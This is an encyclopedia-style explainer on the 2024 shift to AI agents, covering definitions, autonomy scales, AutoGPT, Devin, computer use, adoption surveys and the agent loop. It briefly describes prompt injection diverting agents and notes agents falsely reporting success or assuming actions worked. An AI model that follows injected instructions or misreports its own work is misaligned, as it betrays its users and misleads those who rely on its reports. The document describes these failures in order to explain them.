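# The 2024 shift to AI agents and the rise of autonomous software on the internet

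## What a software agent is, and what came before 2024

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, such as running a program, filling in a web form or sending a message, without a person telling it each step. During 2024 AI companies began building and selling agents alongside chatbots that only answer questions. Computer scientists had already written software agents for the internet in the 1990s, and by the spring of 2023 hobbyists were running agents built on language models. Neither effort produced much that people could rely on, though for different reasons.

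### Models, tools and scaffolds

Today's agents use a language model to choose their actions. A language model is a neural network that developers train to continue text. Given a passage, it computes which fragment is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats. It produces only text, so a model that isn't connected to other software can write "I have cancelled your order" without affecting the order.

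Tools close that gap. A tool is software that the model can call on, such as a web browser, a search engine or a command line. The model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, and the ordinary software around the model, which developers call the scaffold, carries it out and returns the result as more text. The scaffold also keeps the history of the job and enforces limits, such as a cap on spending. The history matters because every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text and images it can take into account at once. Once an early step of a long job falls outside the window, the model cannot use it unless the scaffold puts it back in.

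Suppose a customer's new kettle arrives cracked and she wants a refund. A chatbot can tell her that the shop accepts returns within 30 days and where to find the form, but she has to do the rest herself.

A fixed workflow carries out the return itself, following steps that programmers wrote in advance. She enters an order number, and the program checks the date. If fewer than 30 days have passed, it prints a return label and pays the refund once the warehouse scans the parcel. On day 31 it rejects the return, because nobody wrote another branch. The shop may add a language model to this program, for example to sort complaints into "damaged" and "unwanted", but the program is still a workflow as long as programmers fixed what happens after each category is assigned.

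An agent starts with a goal ("get my money back for the kettle") and a set of tools, here the customer's mailbox and a browser. It might search the mailbox for the receipt, open the shop's returns page, find that the 30 days have run out, look up the manufacturer's warranty, and file a claim there. No programmer scripted the switch from return to warranty. Etzioni and Weld (1995), in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, already treated it as a mark of an agent that it chooses its actions and their order in response to what it finds, instead of following a script. This freedom also allows errors that a scripted workflow could not make, such as accepting store credit that the customer never wanted.

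### Why nobody agrees on a definition

In *Artificial life meets entertainment* (1995), Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab defined autonomous agents as computational systems that sense and act on their own in a complex, changing environment, and by doing so achieve the goals or tasks their designers intended. Her definition came out of artificial life, the study of living things through synthetic ones.

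Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected ten definitions, including Maes's, and tested several on a payroll program. The standard AI textbook of the time defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. If input counts as perceiving and output counts as acting, this definition includes the payroll program and every other program. Maes's definition is stricter, but Franklin and Graesser could not tell whether it excluded the payroll program.

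Franklin and Graesser's definition also requires that an agent act over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails because it runs once and stops until someone calls it again, and the payslips it prints do not normally change its next input. A spell checker that runs on request fails for the same reasons, while one that corrects as the user types might pass. A thermostat also passes, since the heating it switches on changes the temperature it then measures. Franklin and Graesser accepted the thermostat as an agent and conceded that their class was probably too large to be useful without further properties, such as learning or communication.

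Three decades on, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, had a more practical problem. They were cataloguing 30 commercial products and needed a rule for what to let in. They declined to choose among the existing definitions and instead required four properties together:

- **Autonomy:** the system makes consequential decisions without continuous input from its user.
- **Goal complexity:** it breaks a high-level objective into parts. In practice it must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, without step-by-step instructions.
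- **Action on an environment:** it changes things as well as talking about them, which the Index tests as write access to a computer and the ability to choose tools.
- **Generality:** it copes with vague instructions and adapts to new tasks.

The Index excludes the thermostat and the coded returns workflow, which performs several actions but cannot choose its tools. The kettle agent qualifies only if it can also do other things. A system that handled returns for one shop, however cleverly, would meet Maes's definition and probably Franklin and Graesser's, but the Index would exclude it as too narrow. That rule suits a catalogue of widely used general products, but it would be an odd way to decide, say, whether a returns bot needs supervision.

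This explains most of the disagreement. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition grew out of the examples its inventor had in mind, and the purposes differ as much as the examples. They also noticed that "agent" has two everyday meanings, one who acts and one who acts for somebody else with permission, and that authors shift between them. Staufer and colleagues trace separate traditions in cybernetics, software engineering, reinforcement learning and philosophy, among other fields. They also warn that words like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and don't imply human-like intention. This report uses them the same way. Autonomy and the other properties also come in degrees, so any yes-or-no definition has to set a cutoff somewhere.

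### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have long preferred to grade automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces the habit to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work, and to the levels that the car industry uses for self-driving. For AI agents it adopts the scale of Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Each level takes its name from the role left to the user. Applied to the kettle, the scale looks like this:

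| Level | User's role | What happens to the kettle | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The customer runs the return. The agent finds the policy or drafts a complaint when she asks. | Direct every step |
| L2 | Collaborator | They agree on a plan and divide it. The agent fills in the form while she photographs the crack. | Edit the plan, take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks whether she would prefer a refund or a replacement. | Comment, pause, request changes |
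| L4 | Approver | The agent settles on a refund and prepares the claim. It stops for a password, or for a yes before it submits. | Approve, reject, supply what is missing |
| L5 | Observer | The agent completes the claim and works around any obstacle. | Read the log, switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a different request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When an L2 agent reaches a paywalled article, it notifies the user, who decides whether the article is worth getting. An L4 agent asks for a login where it needs one and otherwise ignores articles it cannot open. An L3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, whereas an L4 agent picks a format and asks only for confirmation.

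Their central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a highly capable model ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends partly on the tools available. An agent that runs unattended all day but can use only a calculator has a lot of autonomy and little agency.

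Product names do not reliably indicate an agent's level. Feng and colleagues place Operator, the web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, at L2, although "operator" is the user's role at L1 on their scale. Other scales use the same terms differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, reproduces one in which the AI is the consultant at level 2 and the collaborator at level 3, while Feng and colleagues make the human the collaborator at L2 and the consultant at L3. The compendium also states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but what counts as fully autonomous depends on the scale. One scale it lists requires a system to perform all tasks without oversight, while L5 requires only that the user has no part in the task at hand.

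Assigning a level to a real product is harder than describing the levels. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which an agent starts with no human help and gets more each round until it reaches a set success rate. The amount of help it needed determines its level. This test doesn't fully match their definition, because an unreliable agent built to run unattended would fail the early rounds and get a low level, even though nobody would supervise it in use.

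### The agents of the 1990s

The Internet Softbot, the agent that Etzioni and Weld were building at the University of Washington, had the same basic design as a modern agent. It used software commands for sending mail, printing and transferring files where a robot would use arms and wheels, and commands for listing files and looking people up where a robot would use a camera. The user said what she wanted, and the Softbot worked out how and where to get it. When asked for all of a researcher's technical reports that were not already stored locally, it found his computer, checked which reports that machine offered and which were already on the local disk, and then planned the downloads.

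The program had no general way to interpret an unfamiliar service. Its developers had to describe each command and database by hand in a formal notation, and these descriptions and related background information made up about 30% of the code. Because the program could not process ordinary English, users stated their goals through forms that it translated into logic. It rarely ran for more than a few days without a reboot.

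Other groups built agents for narrower tasks. The August 1995 MIT News article *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* lists several from Maes's laboratory. Maxims tracked how a person handled e-mail and suggested what to do with each new message, NewT looked for news articles similar to those its user had read, and HOMR recommended music by comparing people's tastes. Maes acknowledged that the useful agents of the day each had only one area of expertise. Meanwhile, General Magic had developed Telescript, a language for agents that would travel between machines. A site had to run a Telescript interpreter to receive these agents, and Etzioni and Weld pointed out that few sites ran one.

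In 1999 two British Telecom researchers, Nwana and Ndumu, expressed disappointment with the field in *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*. They asked what it would take for a software agent to book a trip from a town near London to the American east coast. The agent would have to find the airlines' and hotels' systems, which in practice meant using directories that people kept up by hand. It would have to share a vocabulary with those systems, so that "first leg" meant the same thing to both sides. Many of the databases were old and not designed to exchange data with outside systems, so someone would have to write a translator for each. Web pages held the information, but in layouts designed for human readers. Nwana and Ndumu thought research had made good progress on planning and coordination but had largely sidelined these other problems. They could name hardly any deployed systems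 made of several cooperating agents.

Nwana and Ndumu were just as critical of personal assistants of the kind Maes had proposed, which would watch a user work and suggest better ways of doing things. To give useful help with a complicated program, such an assistant would need a deep model of both the task and the user. They found Microsoft's animated paper clip annoying most of the time.

A major obstacle for earlier software agents was that people had to write out in advance, in a form a program could process, what every service and every request meant. A language model greatly reduces that need because it can process pages written for people and instructions in plain English.

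### AutoGPT and the experiments of 2023

On 30 March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT, a free scaffold for OpenAI's language models. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its strongest model, a few weeks earlier. The user typed in a name, a role and up to five goals for the agent. AutoGPT combined these with a fixed set of instructions and a list of about twenty commands, including commands to search Google, open a website, write a file, run Python code and start another agent to do part of the work.

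The model divided the goal into subtasks in its written replies, without a separate planning program. Each reply had to follow a fixed format, with fields for the model's reasoning, a short bulleted plan, a criticism of its own work, and one command. The scaffold ran the command, added the result to the history, and called the model again. One early user set the goal of recommending a pair of headphones. For that goal, the plan might be to search for reviews, compare prices, and write a summary. The model would issue the search command, receive the results, and write a plan again.

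The list of subtasks and the record of which ones were done therefore existed only as text, and the model's context window could hold little text. AutoGPT instructed the model to save important information to files immediately because its short-term memory was limited to about 4,000 words. If a finished step dropped out of the context window and the model had saved no usable note of it, the model had no record that the step was done, so repeating it was a reasonable next action. Users saw agents repeat the same subtask endlessly, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the finite context window when agents went "off the rails".

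Errors also built up because the model judged its own progress. A false statement in one step became a premise for the next, with no person reading along to catch it. Loops also cost money. At GPT-4's lowest price at the time, 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of input (about 750 words), a step that filled the 4,000-word memory cost about 16 cents for input alone, so a hundred pointless repeats would have cost about $16.

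The model could not keep track of a long job, and the standing instructions made things worse by telling it to decide everything independently and never seek the user's help. That wording describes an agent close to L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Avram Piltch, who reviewed the agent for Tom's Hardware that April, suggested that it might be too autonomous to be useful, since it did not ask what he meant or let him correct its course. GPT-Engineer, a project from the same year that wrote whole programs, instead had the model ask the user clarifying questions before it produced any code.

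Researchers also got better results by giving agents narrower tasks. ChemCrow gave a language model 13 expert-designed tools for chemistry work, including organic synthesis and drug discovery. When a language model graded the results, it scored ChemCrow and GPT-4 without the tools nearly equally. Human chemists who checked whether the chemistry was correct and complete rated ChemCrow far higher, so the automatic grader had failed to detect the improvement from the tools.

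People remained interested in AutoGPT despite its weaknesses. It became the top trending project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. One user gave it the goal of destroying humanity, which it reportedly pursued by looking up nuclear weapons and posting rude remarks about people on Twitter. In October 2023, Richards's company raised $12 million to develop it further.

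## What changed in 2024

AutoGPT and the projects that followed it in 2023 were mostly free experiments. In 2024 companies began to sell agents as products, although most of the year's releases were available only to developers, business customers or people on a waiting list.

### Devin and the case for agentic workflows

On 12 March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced a programming agent called Devin. Cognition had raised $21 million in a funding round led by the investment firm Founders Fund. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) claimed that Devin could plan and carry out engineering tasks involving thousands of decisions. Devin worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with a command line, a code editor and a browser. In Cognition's demonstrations it fixed bugs in an open-source project, built and published a website, and completed a paid job from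 Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Prospective users had to join a waiting list.

Wu also wrote that Devin had resolved 13.86% of a random quarter of SWE-bench, a collection of real problems that people have reported in open-source software. The best earlier result was 1.96%, or 4.80% when the testers told the model which files to edit.

Eight days later, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, made a broader argument in *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1* (2024), published in the company's newsletter, The Batch. People mostly used language models in a single pass, which Ng compared to writing an essay from start to finish without a backspace key. In an "agent workflow", the model might instead outline the essay, decide what to look up, write a draft, check it for weak arguments and revise it. Ng thought such workflows might drive more progress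 that year than the next generation of models.

His evidence came from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of them in one pass and the newer GPT-4 solved 67.0%, but GPT-3.5 in an agent loop solved up to 95.1%. The loop therefore raised GPT-3.5's score by up to 47 points, compared with the 19 gained by switching to GPT-4. However, 95.1% was the best result among methods from several research teams. Short programs also suit agent loops unusually well, because a scaffold can run the code and have the model try again if it fails, whereas an essay or a refund claim can't be tested this way.

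In *Welcoming Diverse Approaches Keeps Machine Learning Strong* (2024), Ng proposed using the adjective "agentic" as a matter of degree, so that people could stop arguing over which systems were true agents. He wanted the term to include even fixed workflows, such as a program that always outlines, drafts and revises in that order. He also remarked that, "for now", mainly technical people used the word, so an article containing it was less likely to be marketing. By December, *Agents Ascendant* (2024), DeepLearning.AI's review of the year, was calling "agentic" a buzzword.

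Programmers no longer had to build AI agents from scratch. Microsoft's AutoGen and a framework from the start-up CrewAI, both for coordinating several agents, had appeared in late 2023. LangChain added LangGraph in January 2024, and Meta released Llama Stack in September.

### A reasoning model and agents for business

On 12 September OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Paying ChatGPT subscribers and some developers could use it. The preview could not browse the web or call tools, so it wasn't an agent, but *Agents Ascendant* describes o1 as using "agentic loops". This stretches the term to cover reasoning that changes nothing outside the model.

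OpenAI's o1 mattered for agents because it made better decisions inside them. Cognition tried the preview in its agent Devin. *A review of OpenAI's o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* reports that o1 backtracked and considered other options more often than OpenAI's GPT-4o before settling on a solution, and was more likely to find the root cause of an error instead of treating a symptom. Cognition was evaluating its own product, but its findings concern the accumulating errors that had ruined AutoGPT's long runs.

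Business software companies also introduced tools for building agents that autumn. In late October Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, put Agentforce on general sale at about $2 a conversation. Companies used it to build agents that answer customers' questions and act on their records. On 21 October Microsoft announced that customers of its Copilot Studio would be able to build agents that start work without a prompt, for example when an e-mail arrives, and a public preview followed in November. In both cases the buyer was the deployer, the company that puts the agent to work, and members of the public used these agents only as that company's customers.

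### Computer use

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate ordinary software by viewing screenshots, moving a cursor, clicking and typing. All users could chat with the new model, but only developers had access to the computer-use feature, through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon and Google. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) described the feature as experimental and claimed that no other leading model offered it in a public beta.

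Six companies, including the design-software company Canva and the delivery company DoorDash, had already begun trying it on tasks that took dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps. Replit, which sells an agent that builds apps, was using it to check those apps as the agent built them.

Until then, developers had usually built special tools to suit the model. Anthropic instead had the model use the programs people already have. In principle, a program that can read a screen and click on it does not need the hand-written translators that Nwana and Ndumu called for in 1999.

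Anthropic said it released the feature while it was still unreliable because it wanted feedback from developers and thought an early release was safer. *Developing a computer use model* sets out the safety argument. Anthropic assigns its models to AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at higher levels, and it judged that the new model still belonged at level 2. It thought computer use mainly made the model's existing skills easier to apply. But in a future model that needed level 3 or 4 safeguards because it posed catastrophic risks, the same feature might make those risks worse. Anthropic therefore preferred to introduce computer use and start addressing its safety problems before models became that dangerous.

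Anthropic's safety argument for early release works if developers fix the problems it exposes before more dangerous models arrive. At the launch, Anthropic named prompt injection as one such problem. In prompt injection, text on a web page or in a file contains instructions that divert the agent from what its user asked. Early release had not removed the problem more than a year later, when Staufer and colleagues found documented prompt-injection vulnerabilities in two of the five browser agents they catalogued. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in being first, which is not part of its safety argument.

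The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes tested the upgraded model before release. Anthropic built classifiers, programs that detect when someone is using the feature and whether harm is occurring. With the US presidential election two weeks away, the company monitored election-related requests and steered the model away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites.

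Anthropic said that computer use was slow and often made mistakes. The model had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming, and according to one of Anthropic's two posts, it could not yet attempt dragging or zooming. It worked from a series of still screenshots, so it could miss a notification that appeared and vanished between two of them. Anthropic advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks.

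At launch, the model scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, compared with 7.8% for the next-best system (7.7% in the companion post). The model reached 22.0% when allowed more steps per task. People score roughly 70–75%.

The model made two errors while Anthropic's staff were recording the launch demonstrations. Once, it accidentally clicked to stop a long screen recording, and all the footage was lost. Another time, it left a coding task to look through photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic called both errors amusing, but the first was more serious. An agent that wanders off wastes time but can be brought back to its task, while the lost footage could not be recovered.

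### From November to Operator

On 25 November, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a free, open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. By the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined supported it.

On 10 December Cognition opened Devin to all engineering teams, starting at $500 a month. *Devin is now generally available* (2024) gives advice that is much more modest than the March announcement. It advises customers to choose tasks they already know how to do themselves, tell Devin how to check its work, and keep each session under about three hours. It suggests starting with small bugs and first drafts of code changes. In several of the examples published with the post, people had to correct or finish the work.

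The next day Google introduced Gemini 2.0, which it presented as a model for building agents. Developers could try an experimental version immediately. Only a small group of testers could use Project Mariner, a prototype that used the model to type, scroll and click in a Chrome browser tab.

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025. It could fill in forms and order groceries using a browser that ran on OpenAI's computers, and it returned control to the user for steps such as logging in. Only subscribers to ChatGPT's $200-a-month plan in the United States could use it, but unlike Anthropic's beta, it required no programming.

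### Devin's launch claims and later tests

Answer.AI, a research company whose staff regularly try out AI programming tools, gave Devin 20 real tasks over a month. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) reports three successes, 14 failures and three inconclusive results.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
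| Research | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing an existing project | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Devin successfully moved data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour, with only a few minutes of human attention. One tester had it build a tool for tracking planets by giving it instructions from his phone.

The failures wasted a lot of time because they took so long to recognise. When the team asked for several applications in a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service that doesn't support this, Devin spent over a day on attempts that relied on features it had made up. On another task, a tester worked through Devin's attempts for several hours, gave up, and wrote the feature himself in about 90 minutes. The team could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed. This is arguably worse than the number of failures, since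 a customer who could predict them would not give Devin those tasks.

Answer.AI's trial was small, and the people who chose the tasks also graded them. Several failures involved the company's own unusual development tools. But other tests had similar results. *Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024) describes a test at the AI company Liquid AI that spent $212 on ten tasks. Devin fully completed only the simplest task and partly completed one other. The developer Carl Brown repeated the Upwork job from Cognition's launch video and finished it in 36 minutes, whereas Devin had spent six hours on it and failed, according to ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations*.

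Three successes in 20 tasks is a 15% success rate, close to the 13.86% Cognition had published in March. The tasks were too different for the match to mean much, but a buyer would have learned more about the product from the benchmark figure than from the video.

Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) reports that customers were accepting 67% of Devin's pull requests (proposed code changes) by November 2025, up from 34% a year earlier. This differs from the share of tasks Devin completes, because it leaves out tasks that never produce a pull request and can include ones that people had to correct first. The 34% figure dates from about the time when the two outside tests found full success on 10–15% of tasks. Cognition says that Devin does best on clearly specified work that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours, and worse when someone changes the requirements midway.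 The price has also fallen. VentureBeat's *Devin 2.0 is here* reported that Devin 2.0, released in April 2025, started at $20 a month.

### New products or new labels

The 2025 AI Agent Index provides some evidence that a real shift began in 2024. Of the 30 products it covers, 24 came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025, with a surge beginning in late 2024. The strength of this evidence depends on how Staufer and colleagues chose the 30 products.

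The Index team first used language models to search for products, which produced 95 candidates, and compared these with the previous year's index and other catalogues. Each product had to meet the Index's four requirements for agency. It also had to be significant, which meant having about 10,000 Google searches or 20,000 GitHub stars, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer on one of several lists of significant AI companies. Finally, it had to be publicly available, usable without engineering skills, and suitable for general tasks. The requirement for general use excluded agents that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, but admitted Claude Code, which can do other work by writing programs.

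Twelve of the products are chat applications with tools, five are browser agents, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build their own agents. Seven of the paper's authors filled in 45 fields for each product from public documents and demonstrations, without running performance tests. They invited the companies to correct the entries, and four sent substantive comments.

The count includes only products with write access to a computer, which rules out relabelled chatbots, so it is good evidence that widely used products had gained the ability to act. It is weaker evidence of when they gained it, because any catalogue of software on sale at the end of 2025 will contain many recently released or updated products, and Staufer and colleagues give no comparison with another kind of software. The count also combines 2024 and 2025, so it can't show what changed in 2024 alone. Most of the research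 attention came in 2025, when more than twice as many papers mentioned AI agents as in the previous five years combined.

Staufer and colleagues describe the 13 business platforms as typically workflow builders with agentic actions inside individual steps. They assessed the most capable agent a customer could readily set up, but a company can also use one of these platforms to build something very close to a fixed workflow.

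In June 2025 the research and advisory company Gartner accused many vendors of "agent washing", or rebranding chatbots, assistants and older automation software without giving them substantial abilities as agents. Gartner (2025) estimated that about 130 of the thousands of agent vendors were genuine. The press release includes no list of vendors, no method and no test for what counts as substantial, yet people often repeat the figure as if someone had audited the market. Gartner also sells advice on choosing such products, so it benefits when buyers are unsure.

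Gartner thought the trend had some substance. In the same release, it forecast that a third of business software would include agentic AI by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024, but also that companies would cancel over 40% of their agentic projects by the end of 2027. It is too early to judge the second forecast.

Buyers' accounts make relabelling, or at least overselling, plausible. In a survey published in October 2025, 45% of marketing-technology leaders piloting or using vendors' agents said the products fell short of the promised business performance (Gartner, 2025). The products could just as easily have been weak agents as software mislabelled as agents, and half of the leaders said their own organisations lacked the necessary technical systems. Fortune's *Agentic AI moves beyond hype* (2025) describes the property company Zillow's software for estate agents, which began by summarising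 calls and drafting messages for a person to edit. The article places it at level 1, moving into level 2, on its maturity scale.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The Index selected prominent products that met a definition, while Gartner estimated how many vendors in a much larger market sold real agents. There were probably something like a few dozen capable agents among thousands of relabelled products. Ng's broad use of "agentic" made the relabelling easier, because it let vendors honestly describe a program as somewhat agentic if it called a language model several times in a fixed order.

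### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

The consultancy McKinsey has asked about companies' use of agents in two successive annual surveys. In the first, Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) found that 62% of respondents' organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Mitchell (2025) noted in *McKinsey report shows AI interest but slow scaling* that 23% were scaling agents, or expanding their use beyond trials, usually in only one or two parts of the business. In McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances*, technology companies were the most advanced group, with 24% scaling agents in software engineering.

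*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, August 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June and found that nearly all the growth in scaling agents was at large companies. Among organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, the share scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller ones it rose from 21% to 22%. The share of large organisations doing anything with agents rose only from 70% to 73%. The change therefore came mostly from companies that had already been experimenting and then expanded their use, which is hard to explain if the products did nothing.

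Even so, no more than 12% of respondents reported using agents at scale in any single business function. The survey also can't screen out agent washing, because respondents decided for themselves whether their software met McKinsey's definition of agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps on their own. Someone whose supplier had renamed a chatbot could well have said yes. McKinsey also has an interest in the subject because it advises companies on adopting AI, although its least flattering finding is about profit.

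Only 37% of respondents in 2026 said that AI had made any positive contribution to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, compared with 39% in 2025. Sceptics can fairly point out that this share did not grow as more organisations used agents. But the figure doesn't measure what agents alone contributed, because the question covered every kind of AI, including chatbots, which more organisations were scaling than agents. Respondents also reported only whether there was any effect, so a company whose gain had doubled would give the same answer as before.

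In the survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. At technology companies, the share was 41%. These figures are self-reported, and skipping a single feature was enough to count. But a company that decides against a purchase needs a working replacement, which a chatbot renamed as an agent would not provide. About one in five respondents also said the running costs of AI had limited how much their organisation used it.

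## How an agent turns an instruction into a series of actions

AutoGPT in 2023 and the commercial agents of 2026 share one basic mechanism, the agent loop. A model reads the situation, chooses an action, receives the result and repeats the cycle. The loop has barely changed since AutoGPT, but developers have changed the tools they give the model, how they keep down the cost of processing a long history and, most of all, how they train the model.

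### The agent loop

In outline, the program looks like this:

```
history = [standing instructions, user's goal]

repeat at most 50 times:
    reply = model(history, list of tools)
    add reply to history
    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the user and stop
    result = run the tool call
    add result to history

report: step limit reached
```

Only the line that calls the model involves AI. The rest is the scaffold, which can be very short. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from December 2024, advises developers to start by writing the scaffold themselves, because ready-made frameworks can hide the text sent to the model.

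The text an agent sends to its model contains much more than the user's request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what OpenAI's coding agent Codex sends. Standing instructions and the list of tools come first. Each tool has a name, a description in plain English and a specification of its inputs. The tool for running commands, for example, takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. Codex then adds notes on which folders the agent may write to, when it should ask permission and which folder the user is working in. The user's request comes last.

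The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its inputs. The scaffold adds the tool's output to the history under the call's ID, so the model can match results to requests. Codex also has a tool for updating a plan, whereas AutoGPT's model had to write its plan into every reply.

In another version of the cracked kettle example, the customer asks the agent to get her money back nine days after delivery. The agent can search and read her mail, open web pages, ask her questions and use the shop's returns tool.

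| Step | Action the model requests | Result the scaffold adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the mailbox for "kettle" | Two receipts, one from March and one from this month |
| 2 | Open the newer receipt | Order 48213, delivered nine days ago, with a link to the returns policy |
| 3 | Open the policy | Returns within 30 days; damaged goods need a photograph |
| 4 | Ask the customer for a photograph | A picture of the crack |
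| 5 | Create a return for order 48213, reason "damaged", with the picture | Error: choose a refund or an exchange |
| 6 | Create the same return, with "refund" | Return accepted, with a postage label |
| 7 | Look up the return | Waiting for the parcel; the refund will go to her card |
| 8 | None. The model writes a closing message and attaches the label | The loop stops |

At step 5 the model left out a choice that the shop requires. The error message became part of the history, and the model supplied the missing choice in its next tool call, even though no programmer had written a rule for this mistake.

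The loop stops at step 8 because the reply contains no tool call. Codex and the sample code in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the current documentation for developers, both use this rule. It depends only on what the model writes, not on whether the refund went through. The loop would also have ended if the model had responded to the error at step 5 by telling the customer that her money was on its way. Anthropic warns that its Claude models sometimes assume an action worked without checking, and suggests instructing the model to examine the screen after every step. The agent made a similar check at step 7, when it looked up the return instead of relying on the acceptance message.

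The step limit covers the opposite case, in which the model keeps calling tools indefinitely. Anthropic's sample code allows ten rounds by default, to prevent endless loops and unexpected bills. Such a limit would have reduced the cost of AutoGPT's repetitions, but it would not have helped AutoGPT finish the task.

The wording and design of an agent's tools affect its results a good deal. While building an agent for SWE-bench, the collection of software problems on which Cognition tested Devin, Anthropic's engineers spent more time improving the tools than the main instructions. After the model moved to a different folder, it kept making mistakes with file locations given relative to the current folder. The engineers made the tool accept only full locations, and the mistakes stopped.

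### Reasoning between actions

Agents usually write some reasoning before they act. At step 2, for instance, the model might write that the March receipt is too old to be the right one. Yao, Zhao and colleagues at Princeton and Google developed this way of alternating reasoning with action in *ReAct* (2022), about five months before AutoGPT appeared.

"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" describes adding reasoning to an agent as expanding the set of actions it can choose from. A ReAct agent can choose from both A, the set of ordinary actions, and L, the set of all possible pieces of language. An action from A changes the environment or retrieves something from it, and the agent receives an observation in return. A thought, which comes from L, only adds to the model's context, without affecting the environment or producing an observation. If the model has read the context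 c and writes the thought t, it chooses its next action based on (c, t).

In most of their experiments, Yao and colleagues used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without training it further. They gave it a few worked examples written by people and let it search Wikipedia with three simple commands. They compared ReAct with versions that only reasoned or only acted.

| Method | Multi-step questions answered (HotpotQA) | Claims judged correctly (FEVER) |
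|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only, without Wikipedia | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Actions only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| Reasoning and actions (ReAct) | 27.4% | 60.9% |

Adding thoughts to actions helped on both tests, but only by about two points. On the multi-step questions, ReAct did slightly worse than a model that reasoned from memory. The best result there, 35.1%, came from combining the two methods. The model started with ReAct and, if that produced no answer after seven steps, took the most common of several answers sampled from memory.

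Yao and colleagues read 200 of the attempts and found that the two methods failed in different ways. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures when the model reasoned without Wikipedia, but none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors, which included getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, caused 47% of ReAct's failures. AutoGPT's users ran into the same repetition the following spring.

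ReAct's larger gains came on two simulated tasks. It beat earlier trained systems by 34 percentage points on household chores in a text game and by 10 on shopping on a website. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that interleaving thoughts and actions caused the gain in the text game. In its experiments on that game, performance depended instead on how closely the worked examples resembled the task. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, could worsen the results.

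This is a serious objection to ReAct as a prompting method, but it matters less for the agents of 2026, whose models learn to reason in training and do not need to copy a worked example. When the model in Codex reasons before a tool call, the scaffold sends the reasoning back, in encrypted form, with the next request. Agents therefore still use ReAct's pattern of thought, action and observation, but without the prompting technique that introduced it.

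### The same return through a tool and through the screen

At step 6 the agent created the return with a single tool call:

```
{"name": "create_return",
 "arguments": {"order": "48213",
               "reason": "damaged",
               "remedy": "refund"}}
```

This works only because the shop offers such a tool. Most shops have a website made for people, and there the agent can fall back on computer use. With the order already open and the photograph attached, the same action might go as follows:

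1. The model asks for a screenshot, and the scaffold returns an image of the returns form.
2. The model asks for a left click at (640, 412), the position of the "Reason" menu.
3. It asks for a new screenshot, which shows the menu open.
4. It asks for clicks on "Arrived damaged" at (640, 466) and on "Refund" at (588, 540).
5. It asks for another screenshot to confirm both choices.
6. It clicks "Submit" at (704, 690) and takes a last screenshot, which shows a return number.

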